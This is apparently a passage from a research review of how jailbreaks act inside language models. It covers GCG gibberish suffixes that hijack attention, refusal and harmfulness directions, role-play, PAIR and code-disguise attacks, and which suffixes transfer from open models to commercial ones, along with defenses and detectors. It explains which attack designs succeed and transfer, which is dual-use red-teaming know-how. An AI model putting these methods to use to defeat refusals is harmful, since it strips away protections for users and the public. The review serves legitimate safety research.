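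*Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* found that a measure other than dominance, how strongly a suffix pushes the model's activations away from the refusal direction, helps predict transfer. The two measures could be linked because a dominant suffix may crowd out the information that would otherwise produce the refusal signal, but Ben-Tov and colleagues leave the exact relationship to future work.

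### Weakening the hijacker

If suffixes depend on hijacking, weakening unusually strong attention should stop them. Ben-Tov and colleagues selected the 1% of contributions from the user's message to the template tokens that had the highest attention weights, and reduced them to a tenth of their size. This requires no training, and the defender doesn't need to know which part of the message is the suffix.

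They tested the defense on 1,500 GCG prompts per model, chosen so that 60% succeeded with no defense. To check whether the defense made the models worse at other tasks, they used AlpacaEval, which compares a model's answers to ordinary instructions with a reference model's, and MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test.

| Model | GCG success before | GCG success after | Loss on AlpacaEval | Loss on MMLU |
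|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | 60.0% | 9.3% | 2.2 points | 1.0 point |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 60.0% | 16.3% | 1.0 point | 0.7 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60.0% | 23.7% | 1.6 points | 0.6 points |

The defense cut the success rate by more than half on every model, with a small loss of usefulness. This supports the hijacking explanation, because most of the drop in attack success came from changing just 1% of the contributions. The method is less proven as a practical defense, because GCG did not optimize these suffixes to evade it. An adaptive attack might find suffixes that spread their influence over many weaker contributions. Perplexity filters also looked excellent until attackers took them into account.

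### Gibberish in front of the request

Gibberish can also work when it comes before the request, which complicates the explanation. *Beyond Suffixes* (Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan, 2026) adapted GCG to search for prefixes and compared them with suffixes on five chat models of about 7 billion parameters, using 100 harmful requests. Neither position was consistently better. Prefixes succeeded 60% of the time on Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 45% for suffixes, but on Llama-2-7B prefixes succeeded 35% of the time and suffixes 40%.

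Eddoubi and colleagues measured how much the opening words of the answer attended to the gibberish and to the request. Successful suffixes drew more attention in the later layers, in line with the earlier findings. But when the gibberish came before the request, the attack succeeded even though most layers attended more to the request. A string can evidently suppress refusal without drawing attention away from the request in the later layers.

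The order of the tokens may explain the difference. A token can receive information only from itself and earlier tokens, so a string in front of the request can change how the model processes it, while a suffix can't. The string may alter the activations of the request's tokens so that heavy attention to them no longer leads to a refusal. The early layers did attend more to the gibberish in front, which fits this explanation, but Eddoubi and colleagues didn't test it. They also measured raw attention from the answer, not dominance at the template tokens, so their results don't directly contradict those of Ben-Tov and colleagues.

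### Is there really one refusal direction?

Later work has qualified the claim that a single direction controls refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 sets of refusals, including those made for safety reasons, because a request was unclear or because the model couldn't do the task. The directions differed, although those for safety were relatively similar to each other. Changing activations along any of them still produced much the same tradeoff, in which fewer needless refusals came with fewer refusals of harmful requests. A single direction may therefore summarize safety refusals reasonably well, even if it isn't the only one.

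*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) is a more serious challenge. It looked for a direction that separated refusal from compliance when the requests were equally harmful. The best single direction scored 0.727, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. The direction computed from the difference of averages scored 0.648, and adding it to the activations during a strong attack restored no refusals.

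These results come from prefilling attacks, with activations read from the first few tokens of the answer. Arditi and colleagues compared activations on harmful and harmless requests before the answer began. Their direction may therefore mix the decision to refuse with the recognition of harm, which the harmfulness direction tracks separately. Both sets of results can be correct if one direction can turn refusal on or off for ordinary requests but can't reverse an attack once the answer is under way. A weaker signal along the refusal direction is therefore good evidence that a gibberish suffix affected refusal, but it may capture only part of how the suffix did so.

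### Larger models and models that reason

The most detailed evidence about hijacking covers only GCG suffixes. It comes from a model with 2 billion parameters, with some checks on two others of up to 8 billion. Larger models may resist GCG better. *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) reports average success rates of 62.6% on Qwen2.5-0.5B, 39.9% on Llama-3.2-1B and 4.0% on gpt-oss-20b. But OpenAI also trained gpt-oss-20b to reason about its safety policies before answering, which may have mattered more than size.

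Reasoning alone seems to provide only modest protection. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), suffixes made on Qwen3-4B succeeded 24% to 30% of the time on the much larger Qwen3-235B and about 22% of the time on its reasoning version. However, these attacks made the model follow instructions planted in its data and didn't have to overcome a refusal of a harmful request.

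A reasoning model writes a chain of thought before its answer, so the template tokens at the end of the prompt no longer come just before the answer. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) studied four open-weight reasoning models, including gpt-oss-20b, by sampling several chains of thought for each request and several answers for each chain. Answers from the same chain varied much less than answers from different chains, which shows that the model's state at the end of the prompt doesn't fully determine whether it refuses. Removing a refusal direction increased compliance in all four models, but less reliably than in models that don't reason. It also typically lowered their scores on harmless reasoning tests by 5% to 30%.

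*Beyond a Single Direction* (Yang, Meier et al., 2026) separated the effects of the activations and the chain of thought in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. It started with 100 harmful requests that the model always refused, then pushed the model's activations away from refusal, a technique called steering.

| Steering | Chain of thought | Compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Original, written without steering | 39% |
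| Yes | None | 70% |
| Yes | Rewritten under steering | 94% |
| No | The one written under steering | 48% |

The original chain of thought protected the model, since steering worked much better without it. But the protection disappeared when the model wrote a new chain under steering, and the new chain was enough to make the model comply about half the time after Yang and colleagues stopped steering. A gibberish suffix comes before the chain of thought, so it might bias the reasoning in the same way. This remains an open question because the experiment changed the activations directly and didn't use suffixes.

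## Do readable attacks work the same way inside the model?

A gibberish suffix weakens the refusal direction, and in small models it seems to do this by dominating the information that reaches the end of the prompt. A readable attack can work in more ways, such as by rewording the request so that the model never represents it as harmful. To find out whether the two kinds share a mechanism, researchers have tested whether a change to the activations that stops one attack also stops others, and have measured which internal signals each attack alters.

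### Using one attack to stop another

Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, applied 26 types of jailbreak to 352 harmful requests. Most types came from the 2023 work of Wei and colleagues, including role-play, rules against refusing, and instructions to answer as a poem or a Wikipedia article. Two types used GCG suffixes. For each type that worked, the researchers computed a jailbreak vector from pairs of prompts that contained the same request:

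v = average of [ (activation with the jailbreak) − (activation without it) ]

Using the same request with and without the jailbreak removes most of what is specific to the request's topic and leaves what the jailbreak added. The activations came from a middle layer at the end of the user's instruction.

Ball and colleagues then took 20 successful attacks of each type, none of which they had used to build that type's vector. They subtracted one vector at a time from the activations at every token and checked whether the attacks still succeeded. As a control, they subtracted a random vector of the same length.

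Subtracting the GCG vector stopped every attack on Vicuna-13B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen1.5-14B, including the readable ones. When the random vector was subtracted instead, 57% to 66% of the attacks still succeeded. On Qwen, nine of the eleven vectors from readable attacks also stopped all 240 attacks, including the 20 that used GCG suffixes. Few jailbreaks worked on the three Llama models, so the tests there covered only 37 to 50 successful attacks per model. Subtracting jailbreak vectors reduced these attacks' success rate to between 0% and 18%, compared with 57% to 85% for random vectors.

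The jailbreak vectors also resembled each other. Their cosine similarity averaged 0.49 to 0.66, depending on the model, where 1 means two vectors point the same way and 0 means they are at right angles. Two control vectors were much less similar to the jailbreak vectors. One came from translating requests into Italian, which didn't work as a jailbreak, and the other represented happiness.

### Does subtracting a jailbreak vector simply add refusal?

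These results have a less interesting explanation. Every successful jailbreak turns a refusal into compliance, so every jailbreak vector should contain a component that reduces refusal, however the attack works. Subtracting the vector would then increase refusal. Arditi and colleagues had already made models refuse harmless requests by adding the refusal direction, so it would not be surprising if adding it also stopped jailbreaks. Comparison with a random vector can't rule this out, because a random vector has no particular tendency to point towards refusal.

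Ball and colleagues ran an experiment that helps to assess the objection. They computed a harmfulness direction by contrasting harmful questions with harmless versions of them, removed that direction from each jailbreak vector, and then repeated the test. The table shows how many previously successful attacks still worked, averaged over the vectors.

| Model | Jailbreak vectors | Jailbreak vectors without the harmfulness direction | Random vector |
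|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 2% | 48% | 66% |
| Vicuna-7B | 2% | 40% | 57% |
| Qwen1.5-14B | 0% | 30% | 61% |
| MPT-7B | 5% | 7% | 71% |
| Llama-2-13B | 0% | 58% | 80% |

On the Vicuna models and Llama 2, the jailbreak vectors lost about 70% of their advantage over a random vector. On Qwen they lost about half of it, and on MPT almost none. (The paper also covers two newer Llama models, but it gives both exactly the same figure for the middle column, 35.37%, so at least one of the two is probably an error.)

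The objection therefore explains much, but not all, of the effect on most of the models. The rest could come from a second shared mechanism, or from parts of refusal that the removed direction missed, since one direction probably doesn't capture everything that makes a model refuse. The jailbreak vectors remained nearly as similar to each other after that direction was removed, so they do share something else. But this might just be the presence of extra instructions around the request, which the Italian control lacked. A vector from elaborate jailbreaks that failed would be a better control.

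The side effects are also a reason for caution. Subtracting jailbreak vectors lowered scores on MMLU, the knowledge test, by up to 2.8 points on the Vicuna models and MPT, 5 points on the Llama models and 16 points on Qwen. The vectors stopped attacks most reliably on Qwen, so part of their success there may have come from a large, general disruption of the model.

*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* shows how misleading such a disturbance can be. In its study of prefilling attacks, replacing the full set of activations restored refusal 100% of the time, but so did a control that used activations from harmless text. A fairer test restored only the harmfulness direction. This raised the refusal rate above that of a random change of the same size by 34 percentage points in one case and 17 in the other, so the direction evidently has partial control over refusal.

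### Separating harmfulness from refusal

Ball and colleagues' harmfulness direction may be partly a refusal direction. They computed it from harmful and harmless requests, much as Arditi and colleagues computed the refusal direction, and models usually refuse the harmful requests and answer the harmless ones. To separate harmfulness from refusal, researchers need harmful requests that models answer or harmless requests that they refuse.

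In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), a different group from the one that studied the poem and list suffixes, collected harmful requests that a model accepted and harmless requests that it refused. None of the requests contained a jailbreak.

The researchers examined two positions in the prompt, the last token of the user's instruction and the last of the chat-template tokens that follow it. Deleting the template tokens had made models refuse far less often, which suggested that refusal sometimes forms there. At each position, the researchers averaged the activations for harmful requests that the model refused and, separately, for harmless ones that it accepted. They then checked which average the exceptional requests were closer to.

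At the end of the instruction, the model's activations for harmful requests it accepted were closer to those for other harmful requests. At the last template token, they were closer to those for harmless requests it accepted. Harmless requests that the model refused showed the opposite pattern. The activations therefore seem to reflect harmfulness at the first position and the decision to refuse at the second.

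*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* acknowledges another reading of the second result. The last template token might also represent harmfulness, but inaccurately, which would explain why the model accepts some harmful requests. To test this, the researchers extracted a harmfulness direction at the end of the instruction and a refusal direction at the last template token. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between the two directions was only about 0.1. Adding either direction made models refuse harmless requests, so refusals alone couldn't show what each direction represented.

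Zhao and colleagues therefore designed a task in which the correct answer for a harmful request is an agreeable word. The prompt describes a request and tells the model to answer "Certainly" if the request could cause harm and "No" otherwise. The table shows the typical results they present.

| Request described in the prompt | Normal answer | After changing harmfulness | After adding the refusal direction |
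|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | No | Certainly (direction added) | No |
| Harmful | Certainly | No (direction subtracted) | No |

The second row is the most informative because adding the refusal direction changed the answer for a harmful request to "No", which amounts to calling the request harmless. If that direction represented harm, adding it should have made "Certainly" even more likely, so the two directions evidently have different effects.

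It is less clear what the refusal direction represents. In an online discussion of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, a reader objected that "No" is an answer, whereas a real refusal would be declining to answer. The researchers replied that the direction may work shallowly, by directly producing words associated with refusal. If so, the push towards "No" could hide a change in the model's assessment of harm, so the task can't show that this assessment stayed the same when they added the refusal direction.

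Fine-tuning provides separate evidence that one of the two signals can change without the other. When the researchers trained models to accept harmful requests, the models' internal representation of those requests as harmful barely changed.

### Where readable attacks act

With separate directions for harmfulness and refusal, researchers can test whether an attack hides the harm in a request or prevents the refusal that would normally follow. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested three kinds of readable attack on Llama-3.1-8B: DAN, the role-play prompt; PAIR, in which another model rewrites the request; and CodeAttack, which disguises the request as a programming task. They measured harmfulness at the end of the instruction and refusal at the template tokens, using only successful attacks.

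| Prompt | Harmfulness signal | Refusal signal |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | Present | Present |
| Role-play (DAN) | Present | Suppressed |
| Rewritten by a model (PAIR) | Suppressed, to below the level of harmless prompts | Present |
| Disguised as code (CodeAttack) | Suppressed | Suppressed |

Two of the attacks fit the failures that Wei and colleagues proposed. In role-play, the model represents the harm but doesn't refuse, as we would expect if the instruction to play a character outweighs safety. The code attack looks like mismatched generalization. The model understands the task well enough to complete it, but it doesn't seem to have learned from safety training to connect that kind of text with harm.

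The result for PAIR is harder to explain, because its prompts activated the refusal direction and the model complied anyway. Chua and colleagues make the general claim that successful attacks suppress refusal before the answer begins, but this result doesn't fit that claim. Perhaps the direction captures only part of what determines whether the model refuses, as the work on prefilling attacks also suggests.

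The pattern was also less clear on a second model, Qwen2.5-7B. At the layer the researchers selected, role-play and rewritten prompts both had moderate to high scores on both directions. But in their analysis across all layers, they describe the rewritten prompts as having negative harmfulness scores on both models, especially in the early and late layers. These descriptions of Qwen seem to conflict, so the four-way pattern in the table is best treated as a finding about one model.

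### Harm that registers during the answer

Chua and colleagues also looked for the two signals while the model was writing its answer. They averaged activations over the first 32 tokens of many answers. They used the difference between the averages for harmful and harmless answers as a harmfulness direction for the answer, and the difference between the averages for refusals and harmful answers as a refusal direction.

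During successful role-play and PAIR attacks on Llama, both signals became strong once the model had started answering, even though PAIR had suppressed the harmfulness signal in the prompt. Both were weaker for code disguises, but the answers could still be distinguished from harmless ones. The researchers conclude that the model detects harmful content as it writes, but too late to change its response.

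This may overstate what the model recognizes. The researchers derived the harmfulness direction from harmful answers, so a high score could mean only that the new answer resembles them. They also measured each attack at the token where its signal peaked, which makes the signals look stronger than they typically are. On Qwen, the two answer directions had a cosine similarity of 0.69 in a late layer, so the two measurements overlap heavily there. Even so, the result suggests that an attack can hide the harm in a request without hiding it in the answer, where a defense could still detect it.

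### How harmfulness leads to refusal

If a model represents harm and refusal separately, one may help cause the other. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Yeo, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) tested this on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks the model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. This makes each feature easier to interpret than the raw activations.

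The researchers looked for features that affected refusal in seven categories of harmful request. They called the features that mattered in every category refusal features. The rest, the harm features, seemed to represent particular kinds of harm, such as violence or drugs. When the researchers pushed the harm features below zero, the refusal features fell by 48% on Gemma and 51% on Llama. Making the same change to 100 times as many random features reduced them by only 5% and 19%. The model's representation of the harm in a request therefore appears to be one cause of refusal.

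Yeo and colleagues then studied harmful requests that had been paraphrased to look harmless. They had GPT-4o rewrite each one to make the harm explicit again, and kept the cases in which the model being tested answered the disguised version but refused the explicit one. The table shows how much weaker the features were in the disguised version. For comparison, it includes paraphrases that failed as attacks.

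| Model and outcome | Drop in refusal features | Drop in harm features |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, attack succeeded | 73% | 49% |
| Gemma-2-2B, attack failed | 18% | 30% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, attack succeeded | 40% | 10% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, attack failed | 10% | 5% |

On both models, refusal features dropped much more when the attack succeeded. On Llama, the harm features hardly changed. Chua and colleagues found nearly the opposite for PAIR on the same model, where rewriting suppressed the harmfulness signal and left the refusal signal in place.

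The two studies used different prompts and measured harm differently, and either difference could explain the conflict. "Rewritten prompts" may also be too broad a category. One rewrite may replace every suspicious word, while another keeps the words and adds an innocent purpose, and there is no reason to expect both to have the same effect inside the model. PAIR alone can use role-play, logic or appeals to authority.

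### Gibberish and readable attacks on the same measures

The clearest comparison would measure gibberish suffixes and readable attacks along both directions in the same model. Chua and colleagues left GCG out because Arditi and colleagues had already analyzed it. But that analysis measured only the refusal direction and used one suffix on one small model.

Yeo and colleagues found GCG ineffective on both of their models. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* did find many effective suffixes for Gemma2-2B, after hundreds of searches. Yeo and colleagues instead used fluent suffixes that present the request as fiction or satire, which reduced the refusal features by 72% on Gemma and 35% on Llama. In an example from Gemma, most of the drop came at a single word that framed the request as fictional. After that word, weakening the harm features made little further difference,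 so the word and the harm features seem to affect refusal through overlapping pathways.

Two studies include both kinds of attack. Zhao and colleagues tested adversarial suffixes, persuasion and prompt templates. The refusal signal was weak across the jailbreaks, but the harmfulness signal remained strong for some of them. The researchers used the harmfulness signal to build Latent Guard, a detector that checks whether the activations at the end of the instruction are closer to those of harmful or harmless requests. On Qwen2, it flagged 75% of the persuasion prompts that had broken the model, while Llama Guard 3 flagged 17.8%. Most of these prompts therefore still produced activations closer to those of harmful requests, even though the model answered them.

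Ball and colleagues measured harmfulness for GCG suffixes and various readable jailbreaks. In most of their models, successful attacks of both kinds lowered it. Poems and prompts that surround the request with distracting tasks lowered it most, and GCG appears to have been among the attacks that lowered it least. But the size of the drop did not reliably predict success. One role-play prompt had a fairly small effect on harmfulness in Qwen and still succeeded about 96% of the time.

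These measurements came from the end of the instruction, where Ball and colleagues' harmfulness direction may overlap with refusal. When the researchers repeated the analysis with a direction averaged over the whole instruction, the drops were smaller on every model except MPT. We would expect this if jailbreaks affect refusal more than they affect the representation of harm, although averaging could also have weakened the signal for other reasons.

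Token order gives a firmer reason to expect suffixes and rewritten requests to work differently. Since a suffix comes after the request, it can't change the activations at the request's last word. If the model represents the harm there when it reads the plain request, it still does when a suffix follows. The suffix can only affect whether later tokens use that information, which fits the finding that successful suffixes dominate the template tokens. A rewritten or disguised request can prevent the model from representing the harm at all.

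Suffixes probably do more than lower refusal. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* found that suffixes which work on new requests also tend to push activations at right angles to the refusal direction. This push can't change how strongly the refusal direction is present in the activations, so it must affect something else.

### Detectors that fail on new attacks

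The strongest argument for separate mechanisms comes from attempts to predict which attacks will succeed. In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024) built 10,800 jailbreak attempts from 300 harmful requests and 35 attack methods and tried them on five open-weight models. They then trained probes (small classifiers) to predict success from the activations at the last token of the prompt.

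When the same attack methods appeared in training and testing, the probes were right more than 80% of the time on three models and at least 70% of the time on the other two. The researchers then took the ten most successful methods and left one out of training at a time. On the omitted method, accuracy typically averaged below 70% and was often below the 50% expected from guessing. Only a small share of the probes exceeded 80%. The exception was a Mistral model without safety fine-tuning, on which probes transferred much better.

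Kirch and colleagues conclude that different jailbreaks exploit different features of the prompt, but a probe can fail on a new attack even if the mechanism is the same. If role-play prompts usually work on a model and poems usually don't, a probe can predict success in its training data by telling role-play from poetry, without learning anything about refusal. That distinction wouldn't help with a new attack, and it could mislead the probe if the attack resembled a method that usually failed. Some probes did worse than guessing, which suggests that they learned misleading cues of this kind.

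Some of the tests also included few successful attacks. On Llama-3.2-3B, the best attack worked on only 14% of the 300 requests, or about 42. Transfer may have been better on Mistral partly because more attacks succeeded on it.

The researchers tested whether the features their probes found affect behavior. They altered activations until a probe predicted success, which nearly doubled the rate at which models complied with plain harmful requests. Probes that could represent curved boundaries between success and failure worked better for this than linear probes, which can use only a single direction. The features therefore do more than identify the type of attack. They may be causes of compliance that are specific to some attacks, or they may be mixed with a shared cause that the probes didn't isolate.

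### Different routes to the same last step

The evidence for shared mechanisms is compatible with the evidence for separate ones if attacks begin differently and converge before the answer starts. Experiments on Gemma and Llama suggest that the model first represents the harm in a request, then this representation activates refusal, and refusal determines how the answer begins. A code disguise seems to interfere with the first step, because the model represents the harm only weakly. Role-play leaves the representation of harm in place but stops it from activating refusal. A gibberish suffix also leaves the original request intact, and seems to keep its influence from reaching the end of the prompt.

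Adding refusal late in this sequence should stop all three attacks, which would explain why Ball and colleagues could use one attack's vector against another. A probe trained on several attacks might instead learn the differences between their early stages, and then fail on an attack that starts in a new way. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) found that jailbreak prompts made activations at the last token much less similar to the refusal direction, which supports the idea of a common last step.

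All successful attacks end in compliance, so their effects inside the model must converge to some extent. Jailbreak vectors are moderately similar in the middle layers, which suggests that this convergence begins well before the model chooses its first word. But those vectors average over many prompts, and attacks could still differ considerably with only moderate similarity between them.

PAIR is the main obstacle to this account. If its prompts do leave the refusal signal intact on Llama, a weak refusal signal can't be the last step in every attack. The refusal direction may be an incomplete measure of refusal, or PAIR may work in some other way. To distinguish these possibilities, researchers could restore the harmfulness and refusal signals separately during each kind of attack, with random changes of the same size as a control. If the account is right, restoring harmfulness should help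 against a code disguise but do less against role-play, where the harmfulness signal is already present. For a gibberish suffix, the result should depend on where researchers restore the signal. Strengthening harmfulness at the request might achieve little if the suffix prevents later tokens from using it, but restoring refusal at the template tokens should work.

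## Which attacks carry over from one model to another?

An outsider who wants to attack a commercial chatbot with a gibberish suffix has to make the suffix on an open-weight model and hope it transfers. Whether a suffix transfers also gives a clue to why it works, since one that exploits a quirk of a single network should fail on others.

### The 2023 claim

Zou and colleagues made three suffixes to test transfer. They optimized two on Vicuna-7B and Vicuna-13B, and the third on those models plus two sizes of Guanaco, another open-weight chatbot. They then added the suffixes to 388 new harmful requests and sent them to five commercial models. The table shows the percentage of requests each model answered.

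| Prompt | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | PaLM 2 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 1.8 | 8.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Request plus a plain-English demand for an affirmative opening | 5.7 | 13.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Better of the two Vicuna suffixes | 34.3 | 34.5 | 31.7 | 2.6 | 0 |
| Suffix made on Vicuna and Guanaco | 47.4 | 29.1 | 36.1 | 37.6 | 1.8 |
| At least one of four suffixes | 86.6 | 46.9 | 66.0 | 47.9 | 2.1 |

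The paper's introduction gives a success rate of up to 84% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but in the detailed results only the rate for GPT-3.5 is close to that. The often-quoted 2.1% success rate for Claude applies only to Claude 2.

In the bottom row, the attacker gets four tries, three with separate suffixes and one with all three joined together. The scoring for PaLM 2 is even more generous, because the researchers sampled eight answers to each prompt and counted a success if any of them was harmful. A suffix with a 5% chance of success on each answer would score 34% under that rule.

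Zou and colleagues suspected that the rates on GPT-3.5 were high because Vicuna had learned from ChatGPT's answers, which made it something like a copy of GPT-3.5. Attacks on image classifiers were already known to transfer unusually well between a model and its copies. The researchers proposed making similar copies of Claude and GPT-4 to see whether attacks on those models would improve. A suffix made on Llama models trained on Claude's outputs did transfer better than their other suffixes, but they averaged the results over several commercial models, so the result doesn't show whether the gain came from Claude.

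Claude's low rates may also be partly due to its chat interface, which seemed to use a separate filter that often blocked prompts before the model produced anything.

In the run that used four source models, transfer to the commercial models improved during the first half of the search and then declined, even though the loss on the source models was still falling slightly. The search had apparently begun to fit details of those four models that the commercial ones didn't share.

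### A test on 13 open models

Meade, Patel and Reddy (*Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, 2024) repeated the procedure with the same combinations of source models and tested the suffixes on a wider range of target models. They measured how much a suffix raised the rate of harmful answers above the rate for plain requests, so requests that the model would have answered anyway didn't count toward an attack's success. They used Llama Guard to classify the answers, which is stricter than searching for refusal phrases.

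The suffixes transferred to some models, such as Guanaco-7B and MPT-7B, and failed on others. The average increase was zero on Llama-2-7B-Chat, Gemma-7B and one version of Starling-7B. Meade and colleagues reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but saw little transfer to GPT-4.

The three models with no increase had all been through preference training for safety. Suffixes often failed on such models even when GCG had optimized them on the same model. Suffixes optimized on Llama-2-13B-Chat raised the attack success rate on that model by only 4 points on average. Suffixes didn't transfer in either direction between Llama-2-7B-Chat and Llama-2-13B-Chat, although Meta built both.

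Models that had learned to refuse only by imitating example answers were much easier to attack. For example, Meade and colleagues made a copy of Llama-2-7B-Chat by fine-tuning the base version of Llama 2, which has no chat training, on users' conversations with answers written by Llama-2-7B-Chat. On five sets of plain harmful requests, the copy gave harmful answers 0.2% of the time and the original 0%. But GCG broke the copy within the first few steps of the search and took much longer to break the original.

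The experiment can't show whether the difference comes from preference training or from the amount of safety training, because Llama-2-7B-Chat had probably also been through far more safety training than its copy. It does show that a model's refusal rate on plain requests is a poor predictor of how it will respond to a suffix.

The failures on Llama 2 may also be partly due to the search, since Zou and colleagues had reached 84% success on Llama-2-7B-Chat with a single suffix. Meade and colleagues stopped each search after 24 hours, and some had found nothing by then. They claim only that GCG doesn't reliably find transferable suffixes, not that none exist.

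### Why GCG's suffixes fit one model

*Guiding not Forcing* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that GCG ties a suffix to the model used in the search by requiring the response to open with an exact string. Models differ in their usual wording and layout. One may put the heading of a first step in bold after a blank line, and another may write it in plain text. If the target string doesn't match the model's usual style, part of the search goes toward overriding that style, which doesn't help against any other model.

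The modified prompt includes the opening that the model should write, and places the optimized string before the request. The attack scores only the first few tokens of that opening, so small differences in layout no longer matter. The table shows average success rates over three runs on Llama-3-8B, as judged by a model trained for that task.

| Target | GCG | Modified search |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B (source) | 31.5% | 85.2% |
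| Vicuna-7B | 17.8% | 88.2% |
| Qwen2-7B | 31.5% | 87.5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 46.8% | 72.2% |
| Llama-2-7B | 2.2% | 21.0% |
| GPT-4 | 5.8% | 13.5% |
| Average of all seven targets | 18.4% | 50.3% |

Nearly all of the improvement came from including the opening in the prompt. With that change alone the average was 44.8%, while scoring fewer tokens alone lowered it to 14.1%. The attack that transfers well is therefore partly readable. The main comparison doesn't include the readable part on its own, so it's unclear how much the gibberish contributes. In the 2023 tests, though, a plain demand for an affirmative opening had little effect on any of the commercial models.

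GCG's results also varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 27.6 points around an average of 31.5% on Llama-3-8B itself. When a paper reports how well one suffix transferred, another run of the same search could easily have given a very different number. This is a reason to be careful with the jump from 2.6% to 37.6% on Claude 1 in the 2023 table, which compares individual suffixes.

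Some attacks failed on GPT-4 mainly because the model couldn't understand the prompt, rather than because it refused a harmful request. Zou and colleagues found that a long suffix made by joining shorter ones did worse on GPT-4 than a short one because the model was often confused and asked for clarification. GPT-4 responded similarly to one of the GCG prompts in *Guiding not Forcing*, calling the text jumbled and nonsensical. A suffix that carries over has to leave the request intelligible to the new model as well as stop it from refusing.

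### What predicts whether a suffix will transfer

The largest study of the question, *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, used four small or medium-sized models: Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-1B, Vicuna-13B and Llama-2-7B. For each model, the researchers ran GCG 100 times on each of 100 harmful requests, which produced 10,000 suffixes. They then tried each suffix on the other 99 requests, for a total of 990,000 combinations per model.

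They used these results to fit a statistical model that predicts success from three measurements: how strongly the plain request activates the refusal direction, how far the suffix moves the activations away from that direction (the push), and how far the suffix moves them at right angles to it.

The push was the strongest predictor of success on every model except Vicuna, where the request's refusal signal predicted success better. On Qwen, with the other measurements at their averages, increasing the push by one standard deviation multiplied the odds of success by about 21, enough to raise a 5% chance of success to about 50%. On Llama 3.2, the same increase multiplied the odds by about 3. Movement at right angles to the push was a weaker predictor, and once the push was accounted for, it predicted slightly lower odds of success on Vicuna and Llama 2.

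On every model, similarity between the request GCG made a suffix for and the new request (both being about fraud, for example) explained less than 5% of the variation in success. Some suffixes failed on their original request but worked on others. This fits the view that a suffix acts on refusal in general and contains little that is specific to the topic.

The push may be partly a result of the model's shift towards compliance, because the researchers measured it after adding the suffix, when the model might already have been shifting for some other reason. To test whether the push was a cause, they rewarded GCG for a larger push on Llama 3.2. The average success rate rose from 1.4% to 2.1% in the best of six settings, but fell in the strongest ones. This is some evidence that the push helps attacks succeed, but the effect is small compared with the correlations.

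Ball, Hasrati and colleagues compared how well suffixes transfer between Llama 3.2 and Qwen. Suffixes made on Llama 3.2, which had stronger safety training, worked better on Qwen than Qwen's suffixes did on Llama 3.2. Perhaps a suffix has to be stronger to break a resistant model, and so works more easily on a weaker one. But Qwen was also the easiest of the four models to break with its own suffixes, so the difference may mostly reflect Qwen's weakness. Meade and colleagues found that suffixes made on well-defended models did not transfer consistently, which is evidence against a general rule that suffixes made on more resistant models transfer better.

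### Readable attacks and similar models

In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) tested which attacks work on which models. They applied 33 jailbreak methods to 313 harmful requests and sent the resulting 10,329 prompts to 20 open-weight models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. Most of the methods were readable, including personas, persuasion and encodings, but two used ready-made GCG suffixes. A judge scored ten answers to each prompt on whether the model had refused and on how specific and convincing the answers were.

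The researchers also measured how similarly two models represent ordinary text. They gave each model 10,000 harmless instructions and found the 100 nearest neighbors of each instruction in the model's activations. If G and G′ are the sets of neighboring pairs in the two models, their similarity is

m = |G ∩ G′| / |G ∪ G′|

If each instruction had 50 of its 100 neighbors in common across the two models, the similarity would be 50/150, or about 0.33.

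Prompts that worked more strongly on the source model were more likely to work on the target, and strength on the source predicted success on the target more accurately when the two models were similar. No pair of highly similar models had poor transfer by this measure, although some dissimilar pairs had good transfer. Similarity and transfer were more closely related among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

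Similar models often have related training data, so the correlation alone doesn't show that similarity matters. Angell and colleagues therefore made models more similar. They trained a student model on a teacher's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions, adding the student's own refusals so that it would keep refusing harmful requests. With Gemma-2-27B as the teacher and Qwen2.5-14B as the student, similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42, or from about 44 shared neighbors per hundred to 59.

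In all three pairs the researchers tested, attacks that were strong on the student transferred better to the teacher after the student was trained on the teacher's answers. This held for both the fixed set of jailbreaks and new suffixes generated with a version of GCG. The training data included none of the teacher's responses to harmful requests, so the student can't have copied the teacher's refusals. The result supports the old suspicion about Vicuna and ChatGPT, because it shows that training on a model's ordinary answers can produce a student that is more useful for developing attacks on that model.

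*Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (Angell et al., 2026), a later version of the paper, also reports that persona-style jailbreaks transferred far more often than ciphers. It suggests that natural-language attacks exploit representations that models share, whereas ciphers rely on quirks of particular models. A simpler explanation for at least some of the gap is that a cipher works only on a model that can read it, as the failure of Base64 on GPT-3.5 Turbo showed. The 20 models ranged from 500 million to 70 billion parameters, so some may not have been able to read the ciphers.

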